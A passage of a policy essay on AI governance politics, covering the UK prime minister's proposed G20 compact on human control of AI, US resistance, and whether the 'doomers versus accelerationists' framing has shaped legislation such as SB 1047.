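Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He is trying to build a coalition of governments and wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a Manchester Compact. Its terms would include people's ability to intervene, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

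Burnham combined present and future dangers in one argument. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he cited evidence that AI played a part in a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. Britain's AI Security Institute added that nobody has reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems.

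Burnham is hard to place on a line from optimist to pessimist. He warns that AI could escape human control, yet Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he is prioritising a global agreement over a British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. He may think that a law in one medium-sized country would achieve little, or he may want to avoid a fight with companies. Neither explanation depends much on how likely he thinks catastrophe is. In September he had described the issue as one of authority, saying that governments, not technology companies, should take the biggest decisions (Koopman, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, 2026).

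Almost anyone can support the principle of human control, and OpenAI published its own text on the subject the same day. The terms will be harder to agree on, because governments must decide who carries out the independent checks, which models the checkers can see and how soon companies must report an incident. Without such details, the compact would be the kind of vague agreement that Stix and Maas warn about.

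The G20 also works by consensus, so any member can block a text. At the United Nations in September, Trump rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which Roll Call describes as framing AI as a race. A government that believes it is racing China may refuse limits even if it fears AI, so Burnham needs to persuade Trump that the compact would bind China too. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain is presenting itself as an honest broker, which would help only if the United States and China both wanted a deal.

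### Did the framing change any outcome?

Most of the evidence shows that the two-camp framing coincided with political events, not that it caused them. Opponents of SB 1047 sometimes mocked its supporters as doomers, and Newsom vetoed the bill. But he gave other reasons, large companies lobbied against it, and its penalties were much heavier than those in SB 53, which he later signed. The terms, the lobbying and the politics all changed between the two bills, so comparing them can't show how much the framing mattered.

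Nanotechnology offers slightly more evidence. Stix and Maas cite research by Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin, who argued that popular science media turned a set of uncertainties into a two-sided controversy, and that this influenced policy and research agendas. Kaplan and Radin supported this causal claim with a detailed history. Still, it concerns one technology, and Stix and Maas say only that the division "may have contributed" to the field's weaker influence on policy.

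The preemption fight shows that the framing doesn't always prevent cooperation. Republican governors and Amodei ended up on the same side after journalists had been writing about doomers and accelerationists for more than a year and a half. The framing might still have prevented other alliances, but these would be hard to detect because legislators rarely announce deals they decided not to attempt.

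Researchers could interview legislative staff about which packages they considered, why they dropped them, and whether anyone mentioned how a vote would look. They could also show legislators the same package with or without a headline calling it a victory for one camp. The United States has about 7,400 state legislators. If 15% took part, each version would have about 550 readers, enough to detect a difference in support of roughly eight percentage points but probably not a smaller one.

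### The case for two camps

A simple story helps voters who have little time to consider seven separate questions, and most voters will never read a safety framework. If a campaigner tells them that a candidate wants to slow AI down, they learn something true and useful, even if they don't find out whether the candidate prefers audits or a treaty.

Some simplification may be unavoidable. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal found that legislators' positions on a single left-right scale correctly predict most individual votes in Congress, on subjects as different as taxes and civil rights. Legislators who join parties and vote yes or no will tend to form two sides. If simplification is unavoidable, dividing people by how fast they think AI should develop might at least be more relevant to AI than dividing them by party, and it puts Sanders and Bannon on the same side.

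Dividing the debate into two camps can also mobilise people. Axios thought that even if Sanders's bill failed, it showed he believed there was an audience for much more aggressive policy. A demand for a permanent ban may also help Casar by making his narrower "skinny" bill look moderate. But it could hurt his bill if Republicans come to see every AI safety bill as a step towards Sanders's. Sanders's bill is too recent to show which effect is stronger.

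Some choices do have only two answers. If any superintelligence would kill everyone, then a law that allows even one company to build it fails completely, and no amount of money for retraining or clean air would make up for that. A legislator who holds this belief is right to refuse every package that permits superintelligence. But even that legislator can trade votes on data centres, deepfakes or medical research to win support for a ban, and will probably need to, because people who share the belief are a minority in every legislature that has debated a ban.
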